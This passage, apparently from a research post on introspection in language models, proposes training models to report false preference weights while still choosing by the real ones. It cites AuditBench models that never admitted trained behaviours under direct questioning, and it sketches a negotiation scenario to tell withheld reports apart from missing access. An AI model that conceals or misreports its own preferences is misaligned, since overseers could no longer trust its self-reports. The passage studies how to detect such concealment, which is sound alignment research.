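The simplest way to add concealment to the shopping tasks would be to train it in, as AuditBench did. For half of the characters, researchers could train the model to report a second, false set of random weights while still choosing by the original ones. They could then apply introspection training to other characters and see whether the reports moved from the false weights towards the original ones. There is some precedent for expecting a partial recovery. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, the models never admitted two AuditBench behaviours under direct questioning, but with the adapter they described them in 22% and 26% of responses.

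However, a model that has learned to give false numbers may not have a motive to do so. Researchers could supply a harmless motive in the prompt. For example, Macbeth might be negotiating for a condo with a seller who will charge more for whatever he values most. The model would report his weights in a private note to Macbeth and, in a separate context window, in a message to the seller. If only the message to the seller were inaccurate, the model must have been able to report the weights but withheld them. If both were equally inaccurate, the model probably lacked access to the weights.
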